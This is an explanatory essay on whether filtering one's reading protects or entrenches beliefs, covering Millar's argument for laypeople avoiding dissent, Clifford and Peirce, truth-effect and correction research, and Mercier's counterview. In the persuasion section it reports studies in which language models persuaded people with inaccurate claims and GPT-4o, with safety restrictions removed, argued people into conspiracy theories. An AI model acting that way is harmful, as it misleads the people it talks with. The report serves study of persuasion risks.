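# Information diets: does filtering what you read protect your beliefs or entrench them?

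## What an information diet is and what it is meant to protect

An information diet is the set of sources a person regularly takes in, such as newspapers, books, podcasts, feeds and friends. The phrase usually implies that the person has deliberately left some sources out. People do this to save time, to stay calm or to keep their beliefs true. Writers disagree about whether filtering achieves the last of these. Some hold that readers cannot undo the effect of false or skilfully argued claims and should avoid them. Others reply that the same avoidance hides evidence that would show readers they are wrong.

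In *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity*, the philosopher Boyd Millar imagines a person who knows little about climate change beyond the fact that nearly all climate scientists think the planet is warming, largely because of human activity. She comes across an article headlined "The Science of Climate Change is not Settled." Millar concludes that she should not read it, because she knows too little to spot all of the author's mistakes and may come away believing some of them. The natural answer is that she should read it, since it seems wise to know both sides of an important controversy and nobody will force her to accept the author's claims.

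She is a layperson, someone without expert knowledge of the topic. Millar defines an expert as someone who knows and interprets the available evidence about as well as anyone. By that definition, everyone is a layperson on most topics, as a climate scientist is on vaccines.

The physicist Steven Koonin published an essay very like this article, *Climate Science Is Not Settled*, in the Wall Street Journal in September 2014. Koonin had spent forty years in research, advising and management, and that January he had chaired a workshop on the American Physical Society's climate statement. His essay begins by accepting that greenhouse gases are influencing the climate. Science Feedback's *Analysis of Steve E. Koonin's article "Climate Science is not settled"*, which collects comments from scientists in the field, nonetheless gave it a low credibility rating. The reviewers found inaccurate statements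 about the rate of sea level rise, the ocean's role in climate and the timescale on which carbon dioxide acts. They also thought Koonin over-emphasised the uncertainties. A layperson who does not know how fast the sea is rising cannot catch an inaccurate statement about it. The over-emphasis is even harder to catch, because the uncertainties may be real.

### Filtering before reading, discounting after

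A source filter is a rule for choosing which sources to read. Discounting happens after reading, when the reader gives an article's claims less weight because she distrusts the author or knows how he picked his examples. In *The Obligation to Diversify One's Sources*, the philosopher Alex Worsnip divides a news consumer's decisions into three stages: what to consume, how far to believe it, and how to act on the result. Filtering belongs to the first stage and discounting to the second. For the second stage, *Information Hygiene*, an online forum post, suggests taking something you believe and asking who passed it to you, why you trusted them, and whether new information has come out since.

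If readers could perfectly discount unreliable claims, a filter would do little more than save them time. Psychologists have found reasons to doubt that they can. One is the truth effect, in which a statement seems truer to people who have seen it before. Another is the continued influence effect, in which a false claim keeps affecting people's reasoning after they have seen and accepted a correction.

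Worsnip, who wants people to read more widely, also thinks discounting is weak, but for a different reason. Readers can allow for a slant in their own reading only if they know it is there, and people are bad at detecting their own biases. Supporters of filtering conclude from the weakness of discounting that readers should keep bad material out, while Worsnip concludes that they should not let their reading become lopsided in the first place.

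### How evidence should move a belief

Some arithmetic makes "discounting" precise. Suppose a reader thinks a food additive is 80% likely to be harmless. That 80% is her prior, the probability she gives the claim before seeing the evidence. Then her newspaper reports a study that found harm. Suppose such a report would appear 60% of the time if the additive were harmful and 20% of the time if it were harmless.

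Imagine a hundred additives like this one. Eighty are harmless, and a report of harm appears for 16 of them. Twenty are harmful, and a report appears for 12. Of the 28 additives with a report, 16 are harmless, so the reader should now give her claim a probability of 16/28, or about 57%. This is her posterior, and the move from prior to posterior is updating. Bayes' theorem states the rule in general, with H for the claim and E for the evidence:

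P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

After the report, her probability that the additive is harmless is (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.16 / 0.28. The calculation is quicker in odds. She began at 4 to 1 in favour of "harmless", and the report was three times as likely if the additive was harmful, so she ends at 4 to 3.

Now suppose she learns that the newspaper looks for alarming studies and would have found one to print 60% of the time whether or not the additive was harmful. The report would then appear for 48 of the 80 harmless additives and 12 of the 20 harmful ones. Of the 60 additives with a report, 48 are harmless, which is still 80%, so she should discount the report completely.

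If the ordinary newspaper had carried no report, her probability that the additive was harmless would have risen to about 89%, because 64 of the 72 additives without a report are harmless. Before she opens the paper, she has a 28% chance of ending at 57% and a 72% chance of ending at 89%, which average to 80%, her prior. A reader who updates correctly cannot expect reading to shift her belief in one direction on average. If she expects a source to move her towards falsehood, she is predicting that she will update badly. This matters most when the evidence is free, meaning that she can get it before deciding without spending money or time, because she then can't give either as a reason for not looking.

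### Four grounds for leaving a source out

Readers limit what they read for different reasons. A reader using a reliability filter chooses sources for their record of accuracy or their methods, whatever they conclude. With an agreement filter, she chooses sources whose conclusions match what she already believes. She may also exclude a topic, such as celebrity news, because she has no use for it, or limit herself to one newspaper and half an hour a day because she has other things to do. Limits on topic and volume can leave her ignorant, but they do not by themselves favour one answer to a disputed question. An agreement filter favours the answer she already accepts, and she can use one while sincerely believing that she selects for reliability.

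Worsnip explains how. To believe something is to think it true, so a source that disputes it will look to the believer like a source that gets things wrong. Suppose a reader has views on ten disputed questions and is right about six. Newspaper A agrees with her on all ten. Newspaper B is right on all ten, and so contradicts her on four. She keeps an honest tally of each paper's mistakes:

| | Score she gives it | True score |
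|---|---|---|
| Newspaper A | 10 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 |
| Newspaper B | 6 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |

She cancels her subscription to B. Her rule was only about accuracy, and she applied it honestly, but she judged accuracy by her own beliefs and so kept the paper that shares them. To filter for reliability, she would need a check that does not depend on the beliefs in dispute, such as whether the paper's forecasts came true or whether the documents it cites contain what it reports.

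Examining a news outlet's motives is of limited help to readers. Worsnip thinks the best account of bias concerns why an outlet reports what it does, but concedes that ordinary readers can rarely find this out. A news channel funded by oil money is an easy case, but most outlets' motives are harder to identify.

### Error, misinformation and manipulation

An error is a false statement that the writer believes. Misinformation includes any false or misleading claim, whether or not anyone intends to deceive, so it covers both published errors and lies. Manipulation influences belief by bypassing or exploiting the reader's judgment of the evidence, and it doesn't require a false statement. For example, a campaigner might tell three true and terrible stories about a vaccine and leave out the millions of uneventful doses so that readers will misjudge the risk.

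Koonin's essay shows that one article can have different kinds of fault. According to the reviewers, its statements about sea level were errors, and it over-emphasized uncertainty. If they were right about the emphasis, it was misleading, and so counts as misinformation even if Koonin believed everything he wrote. Neither finding shows that he was manipulating readers.

In *A Response to Stephen Koonin's Call to Inaction* (2014), climate scientists Kerry Emanuel and Susan Solomon credited Koonin with getting several scientific fundamentals right. They objected mainly to his headline claim, which they read as saying that people know too little about the climate to justify significant action. They called that a statement of values, which does not follow from the science in the essay. A layperson might reasonably want to hear the case for such a judgment. But a source filter excludes whole sources,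 so a reader who skips the essay to avoid its errors also misses the fundamentals it gets right and the argument about risk.

### Protection and entrenchment as things to measure

Researchers can test whether a filter protects people's beliefs once they decide what to measure. The obvious measure is accuracy, or how closely beliefs match the facts. Millar cites a 2017 experiment by van der Linden and colleagues, in which people estimated how many climate scientists accept human-caused climate change. Their estimates became more accurate after they read that 97% do, but the gain disappeared when they then read a claim that there is no consensus.

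Accuracy on one question is a poor measure of a person's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Suppose a reader believes 70% of the true headlines she sees and 40% of the false ones. After a month on a new diet, she believes 50% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. She now believes half as many false headlines, which looks like protection, but the gap between the two figures is still 30 points, so she has become more distrustful of headlines in general without getting better at telling which are true.

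Researchers can also check whether confidence matches evidence. About 80% of the claims that a person considers 80% likely should turn out to be true. Researchers can test readiness to change by presenting strong contrary evidence and comparing how far a belief moves with how far it should. The reader who sees the report about the additive and drops only from 80% to 78% should have dropped to 57%.

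A filter protects a reader to the extent that she does better on these measures with it than she would have without it. A belief becomes entrenched when it is more firmly held, or harder to change, without new evidence that warrants it. Whether a belief stays the same doesn't show which has happened. The woman who skips the climate article will probably hold the same view next year, perhaps because it is well supported, or perhaps because she saw nothing that could have changed it. She can also be both protected and entrenched, if her belief is true but she holds it more firmly than her evidence warrants and would keep it if it were false. An experiment that measures only accuracy would miss the entrenchment.

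### From Plato's sophist to Clay Johnson

The comparison between ideas and food goes back at least to Plato's *Protagoras*, in which a young man named Hippocrates is desperate to study with Protagoras, a sophist, or travelling teacher for pay. Socrates asks him whether a sophist is a kind of merchant who sells food for the soul. Such merchants praise everything they sell, though some are deceiving their customers and some don't know which of their goods are good or bad. Someone who buys food can carry it home in a container and ask an expert whether it is fit to eat, but someone who learns a doctrine takes it directly into his soul and leaves either harmed or helped.

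Socrates adds that someone who can tell good doctrines from bad can safely buy them from anybody. Millar later draws a similar line between experts and laypeople. Despite the warning, the two men go to hear Protagoras and plan to consult other wise men afterwards. Socrates' argument that doctrines, unlike food, can't be carried home in a vessel and checked before they are taken in is also weaker now, at least for the written word. A reader in 2014 could look up what climate scientists thought of Koonin's essay before reading it.

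In *The Ethics of Belief*, published in January 1877, the English mathematician and philosopher William Clifford attacked the practice of filtering what one reads to protect a belief. He describes a man who pushes away doubts about a belhe learned in childhood or came to later, and who "purposely avoids the reading of books" that question it. Clifford calls that man's life "one long sin against mankind" and makes no exception for true beliefs.

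In *The Fixation of Belief*, the American philosopher Charles Peirce recalls a friend who begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his opinion on free trade. The friend said that Peirce was no specialist in political economy, so the paper's "fallacies and misstatements" might lead him to believe in protection, the policy of taxing imports. Since Peirce already accepted free trade as the true doctrine and did not wish to believe what was untrue, the friend argued, he should not read the paper. The friend presented this as a concern about reliability, but his argument depended on Peirce already agreeing with free trade, and a protectionist could have made the same argument against reading a free-trade paper.

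Peirce called this way of settling opinion the method of tenacity. A man picks an answer, repeats it to himself, and turns away from whatever might disturb it. Peirce had called the method obstinacy in an 1872 draft, *Four Methods of Settling Opinion*. He is milder than Clifford about the man who practises it, and compares him to an ostrich that hides its head and calmly feels no danger. Peirce writes that it would be impertinent to call the man irrational, because he never set out to be rational. But he objects that the method will fail, because the man will meet others who think differently, it will occur to him that their opinions are as good as his own, and he will lose confidence in his beliefs.

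That prediction fails in an epistemic bubble, a social setting that omits relevant voices. It also fails in an echo chamber, where the people around him actively discredit outside voices, so hearing them changes little.

The modern phrase took hold with Clay Johnson's 2012 book *The Information Diet*. In a passage quoted in The Marginalian's 2012 review, Johnson, who had worked at the Sunlight Foundation, an open-government group, writes that media companies use affirmation the way food companies use salt, fat and sugar in cheap calories, because affirmation outsells plain reporting. "Who wants to hear the truth when they can hear that they're right?" he asks. Psychologists use the term "selective exposure" for the underlying tendency to choose information that agrees with one's existing views.

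Unlike Peirce's friend, who wanted to shut out disagreement, Johnson wants readers to cut down on information they agree with. He also rejects the idea of "information overload" because he doubts that a mind has a maximum capacity for knowledge, and he blames people's habits instead. In the Publishers Weekly interview *Feeding Your Brain Junk*, he recommends starting with local news, blocking notifications, and going to the source, for instance by reading a bill in Congress alongside what journalists and activists say about it. He also asks people to think of junk information as unhealthy rather than in terms of right and wrong.

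The food comparison is weakest when a reader has to judge which sources are good for her. A laboratory can measure the sugar in a drink regardless of what the drinker believes. But to judge a newspaper, a reader has to decide whether what it prints is true, and on most topics she will rely partly on what she learned from other newspapers.

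## What exposure to a false claim does to belief

The case for leaving sources unread depends on the claim that reading a false statement changes the reader's beliefs in a way she can neither prevent nor undo. Psychologists have been testing parts of this claim for decades, and their results depend heavily on what the reader already knows and how she encounters the statement.

### Belief by default

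René Descartes thought that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it. Baruch Spinoza thought that understanding a statement already involves believing it, and that rejecting it takes a second, effortful step. If Spinoza was right, a distracted reader will go on believing things she would otherwise have rejected.

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested this with invented facts about the Hopi language, such as "A tica is a fox." Each statement stayed on a screen for eight seconds, and then the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials a tone also sounded, and participants had to respond to it as fast as they could. Later they tried to recall which label each statement had carried. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, a challenge to Gilbert's theory, give the results:

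| Correct recall of the label | No interruption | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 55% | 58% |
| False statements | 55% | 35% |

The interruption damaged memory only for falsity, as Spinoza's account predicts.

In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone had participants play trial judges and read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other milder. Half of the participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. According to a summary on Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, these distracted readers recommended 5.83 years in prison when the false statements made the crime look milder and nearly twice as long when they made it look worse, compared with 6.03 and 7.03 years for undistracted readers.

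The experimenters had told participants that the red statements came from unrelated crime reports so, as Millar points out, readers didn't know that those statements were false. But a statement about another crime is no evidence about this one, just as the newspaper's report of an alarming study is no evidence about the additive if the paper would have printed it whether or not the additive was harmful. The red statements should therefore not have affected the prison sentence.

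Undistracted readers matter most for an information diet, since someone who can choose whether to read an article can usually choose to read it attentively. Many of Gilbert's analyses did not directly test whether attentive readers were biased, but Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) did in *The Power of the Truth Bias*. They played French versions of the crime reports to 74 psychology students in Brussels. A man and a woman took turns reading, and the experimenters told the students beforehand which speaker would give false information. Half of the students also had to count every form of the verb *avoir*.

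Counting made the students' memory worse in general, but it did not make false statements more influential. Both groups judged the criminal more harshly when the false statements counted against him, with an effect size of d = 0.57 for the attentive students and 0.48 for the distracted ones. (The effect size d is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) Students also remembered false statements as true more often than they remembered true ones as false (d = 0.52), and the more they did so, the more the false statements had affected their judgments. When they misjudged statements they had never heard, they called them false more often than true, so a general tendency to answer "true" does not explain the result.

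In a second experiment, 43 students read the reports aloud from a screen, and the effect on judgment reached d = 1.00 among the attentive students. In a third, also with 43 students, the reports contained as many false statements as true ones, and the effect was d = 0.42. In *Is justice blind or myopic?*, Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2020) gave similar reports to mock jurors and professional judges, and the false information affected both groups' decisions.

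Pantazi and colleagues' fourth experiment in 2018 shows a limit to this effect. Another 43 students read a short summary of each crime and then a list of extra statements, one at a time, each with its label printed underneath. Overall, they mistook false statements for true ones no more often than true ones for false. A small bias (d = 0.23) remained for only some of the statements. The researchers suggest that a list may help people remember each statement together with its label, or that statements seem truer when they fit into a coherent story. A magazine essay is much more like the story than the list, and its false sentences are not marked.

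Distraction made no difference to the bias, so Pantazi and colleagues doubt that the bias arises when people first understand a statement. They think people later forget that it was labelled false. If so, a reader could reject a statement as she reads it and still end up believing it.

Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, also found evidence against Spinoza's account. They showed 208 adults claims about imaginary products, such as a jam made "without additives," most of them with a badge marking the claim as true or false. On Spinoza's account, the mind stores every claim as true unless it adds a "false" tag, so people should remember "false" badges better than "true" ones. Once the researchers had separated memory from guessing, they found that participants remembered both equally well. A reader can still end up believing a false claim,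 however, if she forgets that it was false and then guesses that it was true.

### What background knowledge changes

In *You don't have to believe everything you read*, Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008) argue that Gilbert's participants seemed credulous because they knew nothing about the subjects he used, such as Hopi vocabulary, invented criminals and imaginary jam. People normally compare a statement with what they already believe, and these participants had nothing to compare it with. In two experiments by Richter and colleagues, participants who had relevant beliefs about a subject rejected false assertions about it efficiently, even while doing a second task. In a third, rejection was so automatic that it interfered with giving an affirmative response in a task that had nothing to do with meaning.

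Hasson and colleagues found that people are also protected when learning that a claim is false tells them something. Learning that "this person owns a television" is false tells you the person is unusual, while learning that "this person drinks tea for breakfast" is false tells you almost nothing. Twenty Princeton undergraduates read both kinds of statement, labelled true or false, and interruption made them misremember false statements as true only when the falsity was uninformative. In a second experiment, sixteen students recognised a word implied by a statement more slowly when they did not yet know whether the statement was true than when they knew it was true, which suggests they could understand it without believing it. Both samples are very small.

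Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested whether plausibility matters when a claim is new. In *Plausibility matters*, a preregistered study (one whose plan is fixed in advance), they repeated the Hopi experiment but varied how plausible the statements were. Gilbert's bias disappeared for implausible statements, which participants seemed to treat as false from the start.

So belief is not automatic, and Gilbert's theory is probably wrong as a general account of how people understand sentences. This helps a layperson less than it might seem, because the false claims she is likely to believe are plausible ones on subjects she knows little about, such as the rate of sea level rise. Even if someone tells her a figure is wrong, she still doesn't know the right one.

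### Repetition

Anyone who follows a topic sees the same claims many times. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes one of the first studies of the truth effect, published by Hasher and colleagues in 1977. People judged statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies," then judged a mix of old and new statements two and four weeks later. They rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether true or false.

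The size of the effect is harder to establish. A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues combined 51 studies and found an effect size of d = 0.39 when comparing the same statements before and after repetition, and d = 0.50 when comparing repeated statements with new ones. In *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) set out to update those figures but gave up. Twenty-three of the 51 studies had not reported how much individual scores varied, so Dechêne's team had estimated it from the others. Journals also tend to publish positive results, which inflates averages.

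Since then, researchers have built a database from studies that share their raw data. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (2026) describes 59 studies with 12,249 participants. An online analysis of 49 studies in TED gives an effect of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.84). The people who run the database call this estimate illustrative, because studies with open data aren't a random sample of all studies.

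The standardised effect of 0.70 looks more modest in ordinary units. On a scale from 0 for "false" to 1 for "true," repetition raises the average rating by about 0.08. The estimates imply that people who had to answer either "true" or "false" called a typical new statement true about half the time and a repeated one about 65% of the time.

The effect also varies a lot from person to person. Individual effects in the database have a standard deviation of 0.10 around the average of 0.08, so if they follow a bell curve, about one person in five shows no effect or a reversed one. A reader has no good reason to assume she is one of them. Millar cites research in which cognitive ability and personality had little or no bearing on who is susceptible.

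Distrusting the source doesn't solve the problem either. *Reading is believing* (Henkel and Mattson, 2011) describes five experiments in which undergraduates read statements from one reliable and one unreliable source. The students found statements they had read several times more valid than statements they had read once or never, and this held for both sources. Millar reports that participants who had read a statement three times over two weeks judged it probably or certainly true almost 70% of the time, even though the experimenters had warned them that the source was unreliable. Repetition doesn't explain all of that 70%, since people in such experiments also judge many new statements true.

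The source of a claim seems to matter somewhat. *Examining the Role of Social Information in the Relationship Between Repetition and Belief*, a Vanderbilt dissertation, concludes that a first encounter with a statement increases later belief in it less when the source is untrustworthy, especially if that source is memorable or very unreliable. It also found that hearing a claim repeatedly from one source affected belief about as much as hearing it from many, although several sources would often be better evidence.

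Several recent experiments have looked for ways to weaken the effect:

- Asking people to think about accuracy when they first read a claim. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing*, found no truth effect for advertising claims under this condition, whether people had seen little advertising or a lot.
- Phrasing the claim as a question. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) found that this greatly reduced the effect in experiments with 325 and 235 people.
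- Warning people about the effect. Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, conclude that a warning makes people more sceptical as they read and reduces the credibility a claim gains from repetition.

Millar grants that people can largely avoid the influence of false statements by rating or correcting them as they go, but thinks they must know in advance that the statements are false. Bell's result makes that doubtful, because consumers can seldom know whether an advertisement is true. If Bell's result holds for articles as well as for single claims, laypeople have a defence that doesn't depend on expertise. But they would have to keep asking whether what they read is true throughout a long, fluent article, and none of these experiments had participants do that.

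The truth effect may not be a mistake. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which believing repeated statements more makes a person's beliefs more accurate, provided the source is usually truthful but sometimes makes errors. In the model, repetition does harm when the source is unreliable. This gives readers a reason to choose sources by their reliability, but no reason to avoid reliable sources they disagree with.

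### Correction

A false claim can keep influencing people's reasoning after it has been corrected, which is called the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert published the best-known experiment on this effect in 1994. Participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. They read in one message that there were oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and in a later correction that the closet was empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint when explaining why there was so much smoke.

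Millar gives a more extreme case, in which Green and Donahue (2011) had people read a story and later told some of them that its author had deliberately made it up. The story influenced those readers' related beliefs as much as everyone else's. Gordon and colleagues (2019) used brain imaging to look for the reason, and concluded that the false information stays in memory and becomes active again when people think about related topics.

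These experiments show that a falsehood can keep influencing people after it is corrected, but not how large that influence usually is. Millar cites Walter and colleagues (2020) for the conclusion that corrected readers end up more accurate than uncorrected ones but less accurate than people who never met the falsehood. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*. They also found that corrections don't entirely remove the effect, but the remaining effect was small, with a correlation of 0.05 (a d of about 0.1). Corrections worked less well when people had met the falsehood several times, when it came from a credible source, and when the correction arrived late.

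Millar's other worry is that corrections wear off. In Porter and Wood's 2019 work, the benefits of reading a correction "were not statistically distinguishable from zero after three days" in a wide range of cases. But this matters only if the false claim's effect lasts longer than the correction's. Suppose that 30% of people who never saw a claim believe it, along with 50% of those who have just read it and 35% of those who read it with a correction. Three days later, the last two groups believe it at the same rate. That rate could be 50%, because the corrected readers have forgotten the correction, or 30%, because everybody has forgotten the claim. If it is 30%, the claim no longer affects what readers believe, so it doesn't matter that the correction has faded.

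To tell these apart, researchers need a group that never saw the claim. Porter and Wood included one in *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (2021), which studied participants in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Reading misinformation raised false belief by less than 0.07 points on a five-point scale. Fact-checks lowered it by at least 0.59 points, and most of their effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. On those figures, people who read a falsehood together with its correction ended up more accurate than people who read neither, whereas Millar's argument depends on the opposite. However, these falsehoods were already in circulation, so participants may have seen them before, in which case one more exposure would have added little.

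The effect of repetition on belief fades slowly. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested people immediately, a day, a week and a month after they first read a set of statements. Rated for truth on a seven-point scale, repeated statements averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The gap shrank over time but was still detectable after a month.

Taken together, the studies support the view that a correction usually removes most of a false claim's effect if the reader sees it soon and before the claim has become familiar. They don't support the stronger conclusion that the effect is permanent. However, a layperson who reads a misleading article on her own may never see a correction.

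### What a reader meets first

Someone who reads both sides of an issue has to read one first, and that side may affect how they interpret the other. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch described a person to two groups of students using the same six words. One group heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious," and the other heard the list in reverse. Students who heard the good qualities first formed a better impression. Asch thought that people formed an impression from the first words and interpreted the later ones to fit it, so they might assume that an intelligent person had good reasons for being stubborn.

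If first impressions always won, the choice of a first source on any topic would matter enormously. But often the last item wins. In *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model in which a person holds a degree of belief between 0 and 1 and adjusts it with each new piece of evidence. In a simple version, evidence of strength s changes a belief B as follows:

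Supporting evidence: new B = B + s × (1 − B)

Opposing evidence: new B = B − s × B

Opposing evidence therefore has more effect on a strong belief, which has further to fall. Suppose a reader starts at 0.5 and reads one article on each side, both with a strength of 0.4. If the supporting article comes first, she rises to 0.70 and then drops to 0.42. If the opposing article comes first, she drops to 0.30 and then rises to 0.58. In both cases she ends up leaning towards the article she read last. Someone who followed Bayes' theorem and judged the articles equally strong in opposite directions would finish at 0.5 in either order.

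Hogarth and Einhorn compared the model with earlier experiments. The latest item tended to have the most influence when people updated their opinion after each piece of evidence. The first item tended to have the most influence when the series was long, or when people gave a single judgment at the end of a short series of simple items, as Asch's students did. With a few complex items, the latest tended to have the most influence whether people judged after each item or only at the end. An essay and a rebuttal fit this last case, so on this evidence a layperson who read Koonin and then his critics would probably lean towards the critics. Someone who has spent years with one side's material is more like a person near the end of a long series, where the first item tended to have the most influence.

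First impressions can also survive after people learn that the evidence for them was made up, which psychologists call belief perseverance. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave people two case histories of firefighters. The cases suggested to some participants that risk-takers make better firefighters, and to others that they make worse ones. The experimenters then revealed that they had invented the cases. Participants still believed in the relationship, especially if they had written an explanation of why it would hold before learning this.

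A person who has reasoned that risk-takers act decisively in a crisis still has that thought after the cases are withdrawn, and nobody has refuted it. This is a more worrying source of lasting error than a half-remembered sentence, because the error comes from the reader's own reasoning. Careful reading could make it worse, if careful readers are more likely to work out why a claim might be true.

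### Persuasive argument

Most of these experiments used short statements without supporting arguments. Articles include arguments, and readers might be able to tell good ones from bad ones. Two recent sets of experiments with conversational AI are informative here because the researchers could change how the AI tried to persuade people and check its claims in bulk.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, had nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with 19 language models, and assessed the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Models persuaded people most when they packed their replies with factual claims. But the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. If participants had been good at spotting the errors,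 those methods should have made the models less persuasive. People seem to have responded to the amount of apparent evidence, much of which they couldn't check during the conversation.

That study measured changes in political opinions, which often have no correct answer. *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested beliefs closer to matters of fact. In the study, 2,724 Americans each talked to GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. With its safety restrictions removed, the model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version produced very similar results. Participants also rated the model more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy.

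This is the most direct evidence that a layperson can't rely on the truth to sound more convincing. But two further results are more encouraging. A second conversation that corrected the first reversed the new beliefs. And when the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies, so the truth had an advantage when the persuader had to be accurate. Participants couldn't impose that constraint by judging the arguments they heard, but readers can come close to it by choosing sources with a record of accuracy.

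### Mercier's case that people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks psychologists have badly overestimated human gullibility. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues from evolution that if listeners had believed whatever they heard, speakers would have exploited them, and listeners would have done better to stop listening. Since people do rely on communication, they must have ways of protecting themselves, which Mercier calls open vigilance. They compare claims with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and weigh the reasons they hear.

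Mercier also notes that, outside the laboratory, propaganda and advertising have often failed to persuade people who weren't already sympathetic. When Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections, their best estimate of its effect on whom people voted for was zero. In experiments on advice, people usually stay closer to their own first estimate than to someone else's, even when averaging the two would be more accurate. Mercier concludes that people more often err by trusting too little than by trusting too much.

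*Spotting False News and Doubting True News* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis of how people judge news, supports him. It covered 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by a wide margin (d = 1.12). They were also somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (d = 0.32), so they erred towards disbelief.

The tasks were very different from the one given to the students in Brussels, which may explain the different results. People in news studies usually judge single headlines, and Pantazi and colleagues found almost no bias when they presented statements separately in a list. The researchers also ask people to rate accuracy, which is close to the condition in which Bell and colleagues found no truth effect. And the false headlines often come from fact-checking sites, which pick out striking and frequently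 implausible claims. All of these conditions help people spot false claims, and none of them are present when someone reads a long article on ocean heat.

Mercier sometimes seems to suggest that people tend to doubt claims when they don't know whether they are true. Millar makes the narrower objection that none of the research Mercier cites shows this. The objection seems right as far as it goes. Mercier's best evidence concerns claims that conflict with something people already believe, such as a voter's view of a party she has known for twenty years. Checking claims against existing beliefs protects false beliefs as well as true ones, and people have much less to check against when the subject is new.

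Mercier's strongest reply is that people rarely act on the strange things they say they believe. Many Americans accepted the rumour that a Washington pizzeria was holding children captive, but hardly any of them attempted a rescue. Perhaps people accept falsehoods mainly when little depends on them. That would make misinformation less dangerous than it looks, but it wouldn't make readers' beliefs any more accurate. A layperson who accepts a wrong figure for sea level rise may do nothing with it except repeat it to a friend, which exposes the friend to it once more.

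## The argument that laypeople should leave some material unread

Philosophers who write about the duty to gather evidence usually give experts and laypeople the same advice. Millar thinks this is a mistake. The argument covers only scientific questions on which experts clearly agree, and it runs as follows:

1. False claims about an unfamiliar subject make a layperson's beliefs less accurate, and she can neither prevent the damage nor fully repair it.
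2. Where experts clearly agree, material that rejects their view contains more false claims than material that accepts it.
3. She can find almost all the truths in the dissenting material elsewhere, and the harm outweighs the value of the rest.
4. Experts recognise most of the false claims, and they sometimes learn something from a dissenting colleague.
5. Laypeople, unlike experts, should therefore avoid dissenting material unless they need to read it.

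Experts clearly agree when the great majority of a large group of relevant scientists believe the same answer, give it in their publications, or both. Millar cites research in which about 85% of the relevant scientists who expressed a view, and more than 95% of the papers that took a position, accepted that humans are changing the climate. Other examples are evolution and the safety of vaccines.

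The rule lets a layperson study the evidence for the consensus and does not require her to accept the consensus. But Millar applies it strictly to dissent, even to a book by a legitimate climate scientist, and advises a churchgoer to stay home on the day a religious leader plans to speak against evolution.

This source filter is unusual because, like an agreement filter, it selects material by its conclusion. But it favors the experts' conclusion, which the reader may not share. It is a good shortcut to reliable material as long as dissent from the experts is a good sign of error, though it also excludes careful dissenting studies.

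### Outcomes, duties and virtues

Millar argues that the obligation follows from each of the main theories of right action, once they are adapted to questions of knowledge and belief.

On a consequentialist theory, people ought to do what leads to good results, which here means true beliefs and knowledge. A layperson who reads the dissenting article will probably pick up falsehoods, and even the ones she doesn't believe may cancel the benefit of true claims she has read. This version of the argument depends on how large and lasting the harm is. The experiments on correction suggest that the harm can be small when the reader soon sees a reply, so she has a stronger reason to avoid an unanswered article than one she reads with its rebuttal.

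A duty-based theory, modelled on Kant's ethics, requires people to value true belief for its own sake and forbids them to accept false beliefs in exchange for true ones. A layperson who reads the article in case it contains something important is making that exchange. An expert isn't, because she is unlikely to come away with false beliefs. But good newspapers and textbooks also contain mistakes, so a layperson makes the same exchange whenever she reads about science. If the exchange is always wrong, she should read nothing about science. If it is acceptable when the mistakes are few, the argument is consequentialist again, because she is weighing the harm of false beliefs against the benefit of true ones.

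On a virtue-based theory, people should do what an intellectually virtuous person would characteristically do. Millar thinks that such a person knows how easily an unfamiliar subject could mislead her, and so leaves the article alone. Reading it because she thought she was immune would be overconfident, and reading it for entertainment would be careless. Millar argues that avoiding the article isn't dogmatic, because open-mindedness requires giving an author a fair hearing only when this has a reasonable chance of bringing the reader closer to the truth. An expert who refused to read any dissenting work by other experts would be dogmatic, since she could learn from it at little risk.

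Most laypeople don't know how vulnerable they are. In Millar's view, their ignorance excuses them for breaking the obligation but doesn't remove it. Philosophers who disagree can accept the weaker conclusion that laypeople should avoid the material once they learn about the psychology that makes them vulnerable.

### Levy's earlier rule and the climate sceptic

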